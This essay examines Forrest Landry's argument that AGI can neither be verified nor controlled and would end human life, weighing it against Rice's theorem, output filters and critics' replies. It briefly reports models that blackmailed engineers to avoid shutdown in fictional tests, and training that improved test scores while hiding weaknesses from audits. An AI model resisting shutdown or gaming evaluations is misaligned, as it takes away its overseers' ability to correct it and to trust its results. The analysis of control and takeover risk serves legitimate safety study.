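# Forrest Landry's case that AGI must never be built and that alignment cannot make it safe

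## Landry's claim and the terms it uses

Forrest Landry is an American philosopher and software designer who argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will certainly end human life if people build it and keep it running. AGI is, roughly, a machine that can do any task a person can. Landry thinks making such a machine safe is impossible in the same way that building a perpetual motion machine is, whereas many researchers who fear AGI think it is very hard. He concludes that the only safe policy is not to build AGI.

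Landry argues that nobody can verify or control what an AGI will do, because of limits in mathematics and physics. One of these is Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. He also argues that selection will push self-sustaining machinery towards conditions that suit machines and kill organic life, whatever the builders intended. He calls this substrate-needs convergence.

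### Landry and his readers

Landry came to the subject from outside AI research. *Forrest Landry*, an admiring profile from the Mormon Transhumanist Association, describes his childhood of woodworking in rural Maine and his later software projects for the FBI, the Library of Congress and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He founded Magic Flight, known for portable vaporizers, and wrote *An Immanent Metaphysics*, a book that tries to make metaphysics precise. He has also worked on governance and existential risk with the Consilience Project, a venture of the writer Daniel Schmachtenberger.

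Most of Landry's writing on AI is on his own site, mflb.com. He also comments as flandry39 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and talks on podcasts. He had discussed his metaphysics on The Jim Rutt Show well before he discussed AI there. Two conversations on the show, on 14 and 31 March 2023, are the easiest introduction to his case, but the transcripts are rough and neither side revised them, so their exact wording deserves little weight.

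His written work is much harder to read. He writes research notes in short broken lines, placing replies beneath quoted questions and joining alternatives with slashes ("a/any/the/all"). He defines many of his terms by reference to one another. When a forum thread grows long, he tends to move his answer to his own site, as he did in notes dated 26 January 2025. On 6 February 2025 he also moved his objections to an article on superintelligence policy there, explaining that he needed more specific text formatting.

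This has driven readers away. One mathematically trained researcher skimmed one of Landry's essays and gave up on it after finding an undefined term, "IM triple", and an informal argument that Landry called a proof.

Most people in AI safety who know Landry's argument learned it from other people's summaries. Remmelt Ellen, who helps to run the research programme AI Safety Camp, read one of Landry's drafts, found it both off-putting and hard to dismiss, and spent months questioning him about it. Ellen's forum post *The Control Problem* grew out of more than ten attempts at a summary. Will Petillo drew on that post, a text that Roman Yen had summarised, and recorded conversations to write *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Petillo declined to say whether he thought the argument was true, and said he had at first misunderstood its core claim. These summaries are clearer than Landry's notes,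 but the wording is not his, and he has objected to it in at least one place.

### Narrow AI, AGI and agency

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry first distinguishes narrow AI from AGI by breadth. A narrow AI, such as a medical chatbot or a robot that operates only on a single factory floor, works within one domain. An AGI can respond across many domains and take on more or less any task that a person can do, with a reasonable chance of doing it better.

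Landry has few complaints about some narrow AI systems and considers translation and transcription useful. Other narrow systems worry him a good deal, though he considers the danger smaller than that of AGI. He told Rutt that narrow AI in the wrong hands might bring down a civilisation, but that people could start another, whereas an AGI would leave nobody alive to do so.

Landry also uses the term "APS" to mean "advanced planning systems", software that helps a business or a general form a strategy. Elsewhere in the literature on AI risk, the term is usually stricter and means a system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Landry's version need not act on its own. He still groups it with general AI because a useful plan has to account for everything that is going on at once, which no single-domain system can do.

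Landry defines intelligence as how appropriately a system responds to its situation. He defines agency separately. A system has agency when its actions in the world express an intention, which may have come from someone else. His example is a child who is told early on by an adult that maths is the child's thing, and who goes on to spend a lifetime winning competitions. The intention began with the adult, but nobody would deny that the grown mathematician has agency. Landry leaves out consciousness because his argument doesn't depend on it.

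By this broad definition, even ordinary software has agency. A phone app carries out its developers' intentions, often at the expense of its user's. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry extended the point to large language models, which he thinks have a latent agency drawn from their developers and the many people who wrote the training text. Yet in the same conversation he agreed with Rutt that current systems probably do not have agency. The two remarks are consistent only if "agency" means carrying out other people's purposes in the first and having purposes of one's own in the second, and Landry does not always say which meaning he intends.

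Landry's argument relies partly on the breadth of the definition, though. Animals build nests without knowing why, because the ones that built them left descendants. Landry thinks machinery could likewise come to act as if it meant to survive and spread, with no such goal written in its code.

### What he means by "aligned"

In most AI research, an aligned system is one that does what its developers or users intend. More ambitious definitions require it to act on human values, or on the values people would hold after long reflection. All of these definitions concern what the system is trying to do and for whom.

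In a LessWrong discussion in early 2025, Landry offered a simplified test under which an AGI is "not-aligned" if its continued existence is certain to eventually change all of Earth's habitable zones so much that no existing mammal could survive in them. This would force humanity into premature extinction, along with most other life. He then asked whether such a definition could be made formal enough to support a claim of impossibility.

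A system can easily be aligned in one sense but not the other. Suppose a system runs a country's factories for three centuries exactly as its owners ask, while its heat and waste slowly make the region, and then the world, unlivable. That system is aligned in the usual sense but fails Landry's test. Conversely, a system that cheats its users and wrecks their economy is plainly misaligned in the usual sense, but it passes his test if it leaves the climate and the soil alone.

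This is a very low standard of good behaviour. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, one of the summaries of his argument, likewise uses alignment and safety in "the most basic sense". The low standard helps him rhetorically, since hardly anyone would call a machine safe if it was bound to sterilise the Earth. But it also leaves him a lot to prove. An AGI fails the test only if its mere continued existence makes that outcome certain, however long it takes. To show that alignment is impossible, he has to show that every AGI anyone could build would fail.

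The definition also explains why Landry objected to the title of Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* Petillo starts from a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people) that is aligned in roughly the ordinary sense, and asks whether things would still go wrong. On Landry's definition this assumption barely makes sense, because a machine that is bound to end human life was never aligned. Landry replied that the title describes an outcome and misses the central claim, that every such machine sits in a basin of attraction that draws it towards unsafe conditions. In the discussion beneath the summary, he questioned whether assuming initial alignment even matters if the alignment might last an arbitrarily short time.

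In much of their disagreement, Landry and alignment researchers are addressing different claims. Researchers can make progress in getting models to follow instructions without contradicting Landry, and his claim that alignment is impossible does not show that they must fail at that goal.

### The claim at full strength

Early in their first conversation, Rutt suggested a milder version of Landry's view, that an AGI might not be aligned with people, so nobody could count on it to benefit them. Landry replied that misalignment is guaranteed, which is the central claim of his argument. He is just as categorical in writing, where he says it is "100% possible to know" today that aligning AGI is "100% impossible" with any present or future technology.

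Landry told The Jim Rutt Show that an AGI could do anything that can be done, including the feats of physics and chemistry that enthusiasts promise. But he denies that it would use these abilities for people's benefit for very long, so he calls the benefits of AGI illusory. He describes AGI as the final ecological hazard, one that would permanently end all life on Earth.

Rutt asked Landry about other people's estimates of the risk: 5 to 10% for the median machine learning researcher, 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% for the philosopher William MacAskill, and 90% or more for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. Landry answered that they were all modelling the wrong things, namely how companies and markets will behave and how likely a machine is to seize power. His own estimate was at least 99.99% over what he loosely called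 the next millennia. Most forecasters have a far shorter period in mind, which may explain part of the difference between his estimate and, for example, Aaronson's.

Landry is less definite about the timing than about the outcome. In the first conversation he said people would hand their social power to machines over two or three generations, too gradually to notice. In the second, on The Jim Rutt Show, he said the environmental harm might not show up within a few decades but would do so over hundreds of years, and that within a thousand years toxicity would very probably have reached levels that disable all cellular life. These figures can be read as stages of one process, but he gives no calculation for any of them.

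The process also doesn't require highly intelligent machines. Landry said that the systems could be a tenth as smart as people and still develop into a form that can maintain and reproduce itself. They don't need to be conscious or have a plan, and there doesn't have to be a sudden takeover. His argument would therefore apply even if language models only react to their input and nobody can explain how software could become conscious.

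### How the case differs from Yudkowsky's

Yudkowsky's case rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It resists being switched off because it could then make no more paperclips, and it takes apart everything within reach, including people, for material. In the version Landry and Rutt discussed, a system slightly smarter than a person designs its successor, which does the same, and humanity loses within hours.

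Landry thinks a takeover of this kind could happen, but would probably take a decade or two rather than hours, and he told Rutt that it was not the scenario that concerned him. In his own scenario, the pressure comes from outside the machine, so even a machine with no goals would be subject to it. Companies and armies compete, engineers replace parts that wear out with parts that last, and whatever persists and spreads becomes more common.

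He nevertheless counts Yudkowsky's argument as part of his own, which he says makes him the more pessimistic of the two. He reasons that the slow process indefinitely maintains the conditions under which a sudden takeover could occur, so people who escape the paperclip machine this year face it again every year after. In his view, instrumental convergence, if it happens, only brings about the same end sooner.

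The word "includes" overstates how closely the two arguments fit. Either could fail without refuting the other, and they point to different remedies. If the danger lies in a machine's goals, a reliable way of giving it the right goals would remove the danger, and delay is valuable because it gives people time to find one. If Landry is right, no alignment method would remove the danger. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on his theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

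### Which machines count as AGI

That conclusion depends on what "it" is, and Landry's use of the term AGI shifts. He recorded the first conversation with Rutt in March 2023, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could take in images as well as text. Landry was willing to call GPT-4 a kind of artificial general intelligence "in this specific sense" because it connected several kinds of information and responded appropriately across many fields, which means that AGI, judged by breadth, already existed.

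But *Substrate Needs Convergence* restricts his argument to AI systems comprehensive enough to form "fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems". GPT-4 was not such a system, because it depended on people to make its chips, repair the buildings that housed it, and supply its power. When Rutt suggested that humanity could turn off the electricity, Landry conceded that this would work in the short term.

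One of Landry's written definitions adds the condition that general intelligence across many domains brings an irreducible possibility of self-modification. However, a program might rewrite its own code and still depend on people for all its electricity.

Machinery could also pose the danger Landry describes without meeting his own definition of AGI, which requires a system to do most of what people do. Machinery a tenth as smart as people would fall short of that definition but would still be dangerous in his sense if it could sustain and reproduce itself. A network of narrow systems that ran mines, power stations and chip factories might be enough, and a ban on general intelligence would not cover it.

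Landry uses an economic argument to link generality to self-sufficiency. He argues that because general systems are useful, people will let them take over one job after another, including making and repairing machines, until the machinery no longer needs anyone. This is a forecast about what people will choose to do, so it needs a different kind of evidence from a theorem about what algorithms can decide. The distinction between generality and self-sufficiency also affects what "never build it" means. A ban on general systems was already too late in 2023, but a ban on self-sufficient ones could still prevent something, though it would have to cover factories and supply chains as much as AI laboratories.

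## Why he says AGI cannot be verified or controlled

In his second conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Landry named five conditions for making AGI safe. People would have to know the system's inputs, model its internal workings, use that model to predict its outputs, judge those outputs against a standard of safety, and block any that fail. Suppose a hospital wanted to be certain its AI would never recommend a fatal dose. Staff would need to know what patient records the AI might see, work out what it would recommend for each, recognise the fatal recommendations, and stop them before a nurse acted on them. Landry says that all five conditions are necessary and that none of them holds.

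He has made this claim in a weak form and a strong one. In the first conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, he said it is "not always possible" to know a system's inputs completely and accurately, and he used similar wording for the other four conditions. This is true, but it applies equally to cars. Seventeen days later he allowed that people can know the inputs and the likely behaviour approximately, and can sometimes compare outputs with a standard. But he said they cannot do any of this well enough to meet a threshold proportionate to the danger, like the one the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets for aircraft. If true, this would be damning, but Landry gives no figure for the threshold or for how far short of it engineers would fall.

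Landry calls the impossibility over-determined, meaning that several separate arguments lead to it. Some come from physics. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure a particle's position and momentum together, and relativity puts some distant events beyond observation. These limits don't by themselves rule out control, since they also apply to thermostats, which people can control. Landry relies most on a mathematical argument about what one program can determine about another.

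### The alien message

Landry uses a thought experiment to explain the problem. A radio telescope picks up a clear signal from an alien civilisation, and somebody has to decide whether to read it. The message might be harmless, or it might be a program that prepares the way for the aliens to colonise Earth. A security analyst would like to check it before anyone opens it, just as a virus scanner checks a document that may contain a macro, a small program that could take over the computer.

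In both cases one program has to inspect another and tell whether it is safe, and Landry says no method can do this for an arbitrary message. People can find out what the program does by running it, but by then they have taken the risk. Landry says the same is true of an AGI.

The comparison leaves out the builders, though. Nobody on Earth helped write the aliens' message, so the analyst has to be ready for any message. People who build an AI can choose a design that is easier to check. It is less clear how much this helps with current systems. Developers pick the architecture and the training data, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine what the system does, and nobody fully understands those numbers.

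### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem is about the behaviour of programs, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. A property of that behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that for any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether the program has it. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines.

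The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A perfect safety checker would be able to tell whether any given program would ever issue a harmful command. For any program P, someone could write a new program that silently runs P, throws away the result, and then issues a harmful command. The new program is safe exactly when P never stops. The safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

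*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to alignment. It also describes an AI that runs a built-in copy of the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

So Landry is right that no universal alignment checker can exist, but the theorem only rules out a checker that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

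Melo and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A neural network looks at a picture and outputs a number for how confident it is that the picture shows a cat. The number ought to lie between 0 and 1, but the network might produce 1.7 or −0.3. An engineer can add a last step that turns anything below 0 into 0, turns anything above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest alone:

f(x) = min(1, max(0, x))

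The value f(x) lies between 0 and 1 whatever number x the network produces. This proof covers every picture anyone could show the network, and it would still hold if the network had a trillion parameters that nobody understood. It is a counterexample to Landry's claim that all five conditions are necessary, because the engineer did not have to know the inputs, model the network or predict its output.

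But the proof does not show that the network can recognise a cat. The network could give a dog a score of 0.99 and still satisfy the property the engineer proved. That property was easy to define, but "does not harm people" is much harder.

Engineers have also proved useful properties of serious software. CSER mentions operating systems, and the best-known case is seL4, a small kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do). In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. They could do this because they designed the kernel with the proof in mind. The proof assumes that the hardware works, and it cannot establish that the specification itself is right.

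### Filters, loops and learning

Melo and colleagues generalize the clipping step. They put a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each output, between the AI and the world. When the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default instead. As long as the AI always finishes its computation, everything that leaves the system has passed the judge. Testing every input in advance would be impractical, because an input of only 300 bits, or about 38 characters of plain text, has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms.

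The filter works only if someone can write the judge, and Melo and colleagues consider writing it the main practical difficulty. In the hospital, a rule against doses above a stated maximum is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write a rule that rejects every action that would help make the Earth uninhabitable in 500 years. This difficulty is a much better argument for Landry than Rice's theorem is. It concerns his fourth condition, judging outputs against a standard.

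Verification is harder for an AI agent, a program that calls a model again and again and acts on the results, because a guarantee about each output does not extend to the whole series. A judge might approve a hundred small bank transfers when it would have rejected a single transfer of the total. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This makes its alignment decidable in principle, though perhaps not in any practical length of time, and the agent may still prove to be misaligned. They later published the paper as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but they are clear that decidability does not solve the alignment problem. The counter also does not address Landry's worry, because his test of alignment concerns machines that go on existing rather than ones that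 always stop.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", even across the class of all finite hardware configurations. This answers the objection that Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. For the finite case, the proof uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide which logical statements are true in every finite structure.

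This supports part of Landry's case, but an engineer can give up one of the three requirements. A checker that gives up completeness might never approve an unsafe system, but it might also reject many safe ones. Programmers use such checkers all the time. The theorem does not settle whether one could approve anything as capable as an AGI, and that question is still open.

Landry argues that an AGI counts as an arbitrary program rather than a particular one, because it learns and neither its makers nor the AGI itself can predict what it will learn. This doesn't follow, because a program that learns is still a particular program. The clipping proof holds however much the network learns, provided the network cannot rewrite the clipping step. An AGI that modifies itself might be able to rewrite that step, and someone would then have to prove that each new version keeps the protection. Gumbau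 Mezquita treats this problem separately from checking a fixed system.

### Ten per cent over ten minutes

Landry argues that Rice's theorem rules out much more than certainty about an AI's alignment. He told Rutt that, in the general case, nobody can assert that an AI will be even 10% aligned for even ten minutes. In the comments beneath *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, Ellen wrote that Landry's podcast answers on the theorem need more explanation, and pointed readers to a written Q&A on his site. Landry also made this claim in writing in early 2025, when he said that the theorem rules out even approximate prediction in the general case.

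The theorem does not support this, because it does not deal with percentages or probabilities. It shows that any checker must fail on at least some programs, which is compatible with a checker that works on nearly all the programs anyone cares about.

The time limit weakens the claim further. A program's behavior on a given input over a fixed number of steps is decidable, because one can run a copy for that many steps. In practice, nobody knows in advance which inputs an AI will meet over ten minutes, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. This is a serious practical problem of computing time and coverage, but testing some inputs is better than testing none.

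Landry first limited his claim with the phrase "in the general case". Read that way, it is about a method that has to handle any program, and we can learn little from it about a system that engineers designed and studied. But he soon dropped the qualification and told Rutt that "we have literally no information" about an AI's internal state at an arbitrary future time. CSER's researchers take nearly the opposite view of ordinary programs, saying it takes deliberate effort to write one whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.

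### Bridges and a million test probes

Rutt, who had taken a few civil engineering courses, objected that nobody can guarantee that a bridge is safe either. Engineers reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use, but they don't design it to survive a magnitude 11 earthquake directly beneath it or a 500-mile-an-hour wind. Rutt concluded that AI safety is an engineering problem and that Rice's theorem is not particularly relevant.

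Landry replied that bridges are predictable in a way that AI is not. Engineers have equations for stresses and forces, and real bridges behave much as the equations predict. He compared this to an infinite sum that converges, where adding terms brings you closer to the answer. With AI, he said, the sum does not converge, and more work does not improve the approximation.

He has a point, because no theory of neural networks is yet as dependable as the theory of steel beams. But Rice's theorem doesn't show that people can't develop a better one. His reply is also hard to reconcile with his admission, earlier in the same conversation, that people can approximately understand what an AI might do.

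Rutt then suggested that testers could do without a theory by sending a language model a million probes and collecting statistics on its outputs, as they do with other complicated software. If a million probes drawn at random from some population of inputs produce no failures, a tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for that population is below three in a million.

Landry basically agreed, but said the method stops working once a system's outputs start to affect its later inputs. For example, people publish what GPT-4 writes, and the articles become training data for its successor. The inputs then no longer match the population that the testers' statistics describe. Over time, these feedback loops can settle into stable patterns, and nobody can know beforehand whether one of those patterns is catastrophic.

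This is his best reply to Rutt. The figure of three in a million holds only while the inputs resemble the ones in the test, and a widely used AI changes the world that its inputs come from. Repeating the tests as conditions change catches slow drift, but not a failure that is irreversible the first time it happens. The threshold could also be as demanding as it is in aviation, where regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take some three billion hours without a failure.

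Landry also expects people to stop overseeing AI over time, and says Rice's theorem prevents machines from taking over that role. This again overextends the theorem, which rules out a perfect machine overseer for all programs. Human inspectors are not perfect either, and a machine that catches most dangerous actions would still be useful. When Rutt proposed watching the system minute by minute and stepping in if it diverged, Landry asked who would hold the power that such visibility brings. He had already asked how anyone would know that a system that seemed to follow instructions was not serving its own interests. Both are good questions, but neither depends on Rice's theorem.

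### The Boeing example

A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* objected, much like Rutt, that people run many complicated systems with very low failure rates, partly by spending extra on backups so that small errors cancel out. Landry answered that control fails wherever intelligence forgot to look, and gave the example of the Boeing 737 that lost part of its fuselage in flight in January 2024. Boeing and the FAA both had procedures that should have prevented this, and they had tightened control after two earlier 737 Max crashes. He imagined that one worker, distracted by a text message, forgot the bolts, and that another, who had quarrelled with his girlfriend, never inspected them.

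Boeing told its employees that the missing part, a door plug, came off because of a "quality escape" in its factory. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, cited Boeing's complicated instructions for removing parts, inadequate training of manufacturing staff and ineffective corrective actions, and ineffective FAA oversight that let the problems persist. These are failures to fix known kinds of problem. They support the view that companies under pressure control things badly, but they don't show that nobody could have controlled the cause.

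Landry also argues more generally that any model people use to control something has to be simpler than the world, so somebody must decide which factors to leave out. They can't find out whether they chose well by adding another layer of control. He concedes that control works for most problems most of the time, and that more intelligence usually improves it. But he says that with an AGI, the number of relevant unknown factors will never shrink, because the system is itself learning.

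He asserts that last step without proving it, but the comparison with aircraft supports him in another way. The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* argues that many people misunderstand how aircraft became so reliable, and think of engineering as an objective process governed by rules. If much of that reliability came from decades of crashes and fixes, nobody could repeat the process with a machine whose first serious failure might leave no chance to fix it.

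### What training can and cannot shape

Landry's remark about ten minutes also conflicts with experiments. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this in older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The researchers changed the model's behaviour in situations quite unlike the ones they trained it on, which would be hard to explain if people knew nothing about what such systems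 will do.

The same work gives Landry some support. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results on separate audits, so anyone relying on the test would have thought the model safer than it was. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on what they read earlier about how they should behave. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means that fine-tuning alone does not determine the model's values.

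Researchers can therefore predict and shape some of what current models do, but not reliably. These models depend on people for power, chips and repairs, so the experiments cannot test Landry's claim about what self-sustaining machinery would do over centuries.

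## Why he says an aligned AGI would still end human life

The second half of Landry's case, substrate-needs convergence, applies even to an AGI whose goals match people's. An AGI's substrate is the hardware it exists in and depends on, meaning chips, power stations and the factories that make them. Landry says that this hardware would have needs of its own, and that meeting them would eventually kill everyone.

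Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets out the argument in nine steps, which reduce to five claims: machinery wears out and needs replacing; versions that persist and spread outlast the rest; competition removes people from the process; failures of control accumulate; and machines do best in conditions that kill organic life. Petillo argues only that this reasoning is plausible, but Landry says the conclusion is certain, so he needs every step to be true.

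### Parts that last

Landry's argument starts with maintenance. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that anything physical corrodes, and that engineers who are tired of replacing a part will design one that corrodes less or does more. After enough repairs, he argues, the hardware ends up in forms that persist and keep growing.

Rutt could not see why a network with no inner life would want to preserve itself. Landry agreed that it wouldn't, and compared it to the first living cells, which had no wish to reproduce either. Rutt said that plenty of early cells probably couldn't reproduce, and Landry answered that those are no longer here. When Rutt then imagined 10,000 early AGIs in 2050, a few of which tend to expand, and asked whether those few would dominate by 2100, Landry said that this was the argument.

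The arithmetic works. If ten of the 10,000 machines increased in number by 20% a year and the rest stayed as they were, there would be about 91,000 of them after 50 years, or nine-tenths of the total. But this happens only if new machines inherit the tendency to expand and nothing stops them.

One commenter on LessWrong proposed stopping the process by suppressing the variation that selection needs. Error-correcting codes can make copying errors as rare as an engineer likes. The simplest code stores three copies of each bit and takes a majority vote. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion.

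Ellen replied that the mathematics behind such codes covers a message sent through a single channel, while an AGI's hardware would exchange signals with its surroundings through many channels. He also doubted that accuracy at the level of bits carries over to higher-level tasks, such as spotting a malicious program. He is right, since a code preserves a harmful program as faithfully as a harmless one. An AGI that learns also changes its own software on purpose, and a code would not detect those changes as errors.

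Still, a designer might use codes to protect something small, such as the rules about which machines anyone may build, and let the rest of the system learn. The commenter suggested a supervising AI that would work like an immune system and suppress any part that began to multiply. Ellen answered that immune systems evolved because they helped their hosts survive. A system that protected people at the machines' expense would put those machines at a disadvantage, so selection would remove it. This argument depends on there being rival machines without that handicap.

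### One AGI or many

The same commenter argued that a single AGI would have no competitors, and so would face no immediate pressure to adapt. Ellen and Linda Linsefors, who helps organise AI Safety Camp, both replied that its parts could compete with one another. A human body is a single organism, but cancer cells and viruses still multiply inside it. Linsefors added that a cancer usually dies with its host, leaving other people unharmed, whereas a lone AGI would need nearly perfect defences. She still thought that several competing AGIs would be worse.

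Cancer is a better model for software than for hardware, and a more worrying one, because programs can copy themselves far more easily. Unlike a cancer cell, an electric motor cannot reproduce by itself. A factory has to make it, so whoever controls the factory's orders also controls which designs spread. People turned wolves into dogs long before they knew about genes, by choosing which animals would breed. An AGI that controlled every chip factory could do something similar with its own parts.

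Ellen's general answer is that a control system can act only on what it senses and models, whereas selection acts on any physical effect that helps a part persist or spread. Mitchell Porter, a commenter who debated this with Ellen, agreed that this selection pressure was real but saw no reason why it must outweigh every opposing pressure. Porter's doubt is reasonable, because the dog breeder controlled the one step that every puppy depended on while understanding almost none of what selection was acting on. Ellen would need to show that an AGI could not keep control of any such step.

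### How people drop out of the process

Rutt suggested that people could agree to forbid self-modification and any growth that humans had not directed. Landry conceded that this seemed to work in the short term. But improvements can enter wherever a company designs or makes machinery, and he doubted that anyone could find all those places and keep them closed forever. Rutt said that nobody could eliminate such feedback in a capitalist economy anyway, and Landry replied that Rutt had just made the argument himself.

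Landry's explanation is the multipolar trap, in which competitors each act in their own interest and together produce an outcome they would all rather avoid. Rutt's example was an arms race between great powers. He pointed out that an autonomous tank is probably easier to build than a self-driving car, because its designers don't have to keep it from running over a shopper. In such a race, machines built without regard for the people around them have an advantage.

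The trap leads to economic decoupling, in which the machine economy stops needing human labour, thought or customers. People have leverage from being able to refuse to cooperate only while they still do some of the work or buy some of the products.

Landry makes this argument in a dialogue called *No People as Pets*. In Roman Yen's summary, all human trade comes down to physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Machines would do the first two better than people and have no use for human reproduction. People would therefore have nothing to offer in return for a habitable place to live.

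People could plausibly lose their bargaining power, but it doesn't follow that they would get nothing. Pensioners and shareholders can receive an income without working because the law protects their claims. Decoupling would leave people with nothing only if it destroyed those claims too. Landry expects people to gradually give up their power, but that is a prediction about politics that the economics alone does not establish.

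Linsefors's more basic objection was that the dialogue shows an AGI would have no selfish reason to look after people, which alignment researchers already believe. They hope to build an AGI that cares about people for their own sake.

### A shared metabolism

Landry replied to Linsefors that alignment itself depends on metabolism. An agent can pursue goals only if it takes in energy and spends it. To be aligned with people, it has to spend that energy in ways that support their lives as well as its own existence. He concluded that two agents' interests will converge over time to the degree that they share a metabolism, and diverge to the degree that they don't. He called this "the general theory of alignment convergence". Machines use a much wider range of elements and energy sources than organisms do, so on this theory their interests must diverge from those of humans.

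Everyday biology gives little support to the theory. People have nearly the same metabolism as pigs and rats, yet they eat pigs and poison rats. Organisms often compete because they need the same things. Plants and animals take in different things and benefit from the difference, since plants release the oxygen that animals breathe. Even Yen concedes in the summary that a carbon-based AGI would still compete with people for resources, and notes that humans outcompeted chimpanzees.

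A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Petillo points out in the summary that people who wreck the biosphere also destroy themselves, which gives them a reason to stop. A self-sufficient AGI could poison the air without harming itself. That removes one important safeguard, but the AGI might have others, including its values.

Porter offered India's cows as an example of values restraining a stronger species. Hindus could eat them, but the majority has never accepted this. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, that people and cows need much the same environment, and that virtually all the machines would have to show the same restraint. The last point is the strongest, because even a few expanding machines might multiply without limit, unlike a few people who eat beef. The appeal to age is weaker, because Ellen reports that Landry expects machine evolution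 to cause extinction in under 500 years, a much shorter time than Hinduism has lasted. However, Ellen also expects machines to reproduce in days or months, which would allow many generations in that time.

### Lapses that add up

According to Yen's summary of the dialogue, people could survive only behind a barrier between their ecosystem and the machines'. The machines would have to maintain it, since people would lack the strength. The barrier would also have to be perfect forever, because a single hole could let in something that replicates and consumes everything on the other side.

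Whether small failures grow into large ones depends on the system. Petillo contrasts a gas with three bodies orbiting one another. The random movements of gas molecules average out, so the gas's pressure is easy to predict. With three orbiting bodies, a tiny error in measuring their positions can grow until the prediction is useless. Landry's argument requires an AGI's effects on the world to resemble the orbits. But engineers deliberately design many systems to damp their errors.

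In a later discussion, Petillo expressed the problem as a formula:

y = x^a − x^b

Here y is the AI's effect on the world, with positive values good, and x is its capability. The exponent a describes how fast its power to control itself grows with capability, and b describes how fast the number of things needing control grows. If a = 2 and b = 3, the effect is +0.125 at x = 0.5 but −4 at x = 2. Whenever b is larger than a, any AI with capability above 1 does harm, and more capability increases the harm.

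Landry asserts the same inequality in words. If it holds, greater intelligence cannot help, because it adds to the problem faster than to the solution. But the formula only restates the claim. Petillo admitted not knowing what a proof that b exceeds a would look like, and Landry doesn't give one in the same discussion.

### A protective AGI

Another commenter, who goes by Dakara, compared an aligned AGI to a guardian angel. It could not foresee every danger, but people can't either, and they would be safer with its help. To stop its values from drifting, it could build a hundred layers of defence, along with monitors that check one another and vote on repairs.

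Landry replied that calling a machine aligned does not make it so, and compared assuming alignment to assuming that a benevolent God exists. This was a little unfair, since Dakara was answering Petillo's question, which assumes the AGI is aligned. Landry's better reply was that the more powerful the AGI, the more damage a single mistake could do. He compared such an AGI to a nuclear bomb trying to contain its own explosion because it wanted to.

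Extra layers help only if they fail independently. If each of a hundred layers had an independent 10% chance of failing, all of them would fail together once in 10^100 times. But one AGI would have designed them all. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they share a fatal flaw, the risk stays at about one in a thousand however many layers it adds. Ellen makes the related point that monitoring removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the others to spread.

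Dakara also suggested that the AGI could help humanity for 20 years and then destroy itself, before selection had time to change it. Landry answered that there might be several AGIs and one might refuse, and that some subsystems might try to preserve themselves. He thought the idea needed too many assumptions.

A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suggested that an aligned AGI that accepted Landry's argument would presumably shut itself down, like a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf and kills himself to save his neighbours. Landry replied that the story assumes the AGI is aligned, which is the point in question. He added that an AGI that found alignment impossible might stop caring about people and pursue some other goal. Ellen worried that, before the AGI discovered the danger, selection might already have disabled its ability to shut down. Petillo thought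 the timing mattered, because an AGI still inside a laboratory might only have to convince its operators, while one that shut down after spreading worldwide could leave behind the parts that were hardest to switch off.

Landry's claim is about machines that go on existing, so the possibility of an AGI that destroys itself does not refute it. That possibility still matters to whether people should ever build one, because keeping a machine safe for 20 years is much easier than keeping it safe forever. But nobody in these exchanges showed how to guarantee that the machine would destroy itself.

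### Does the risk keep falling?

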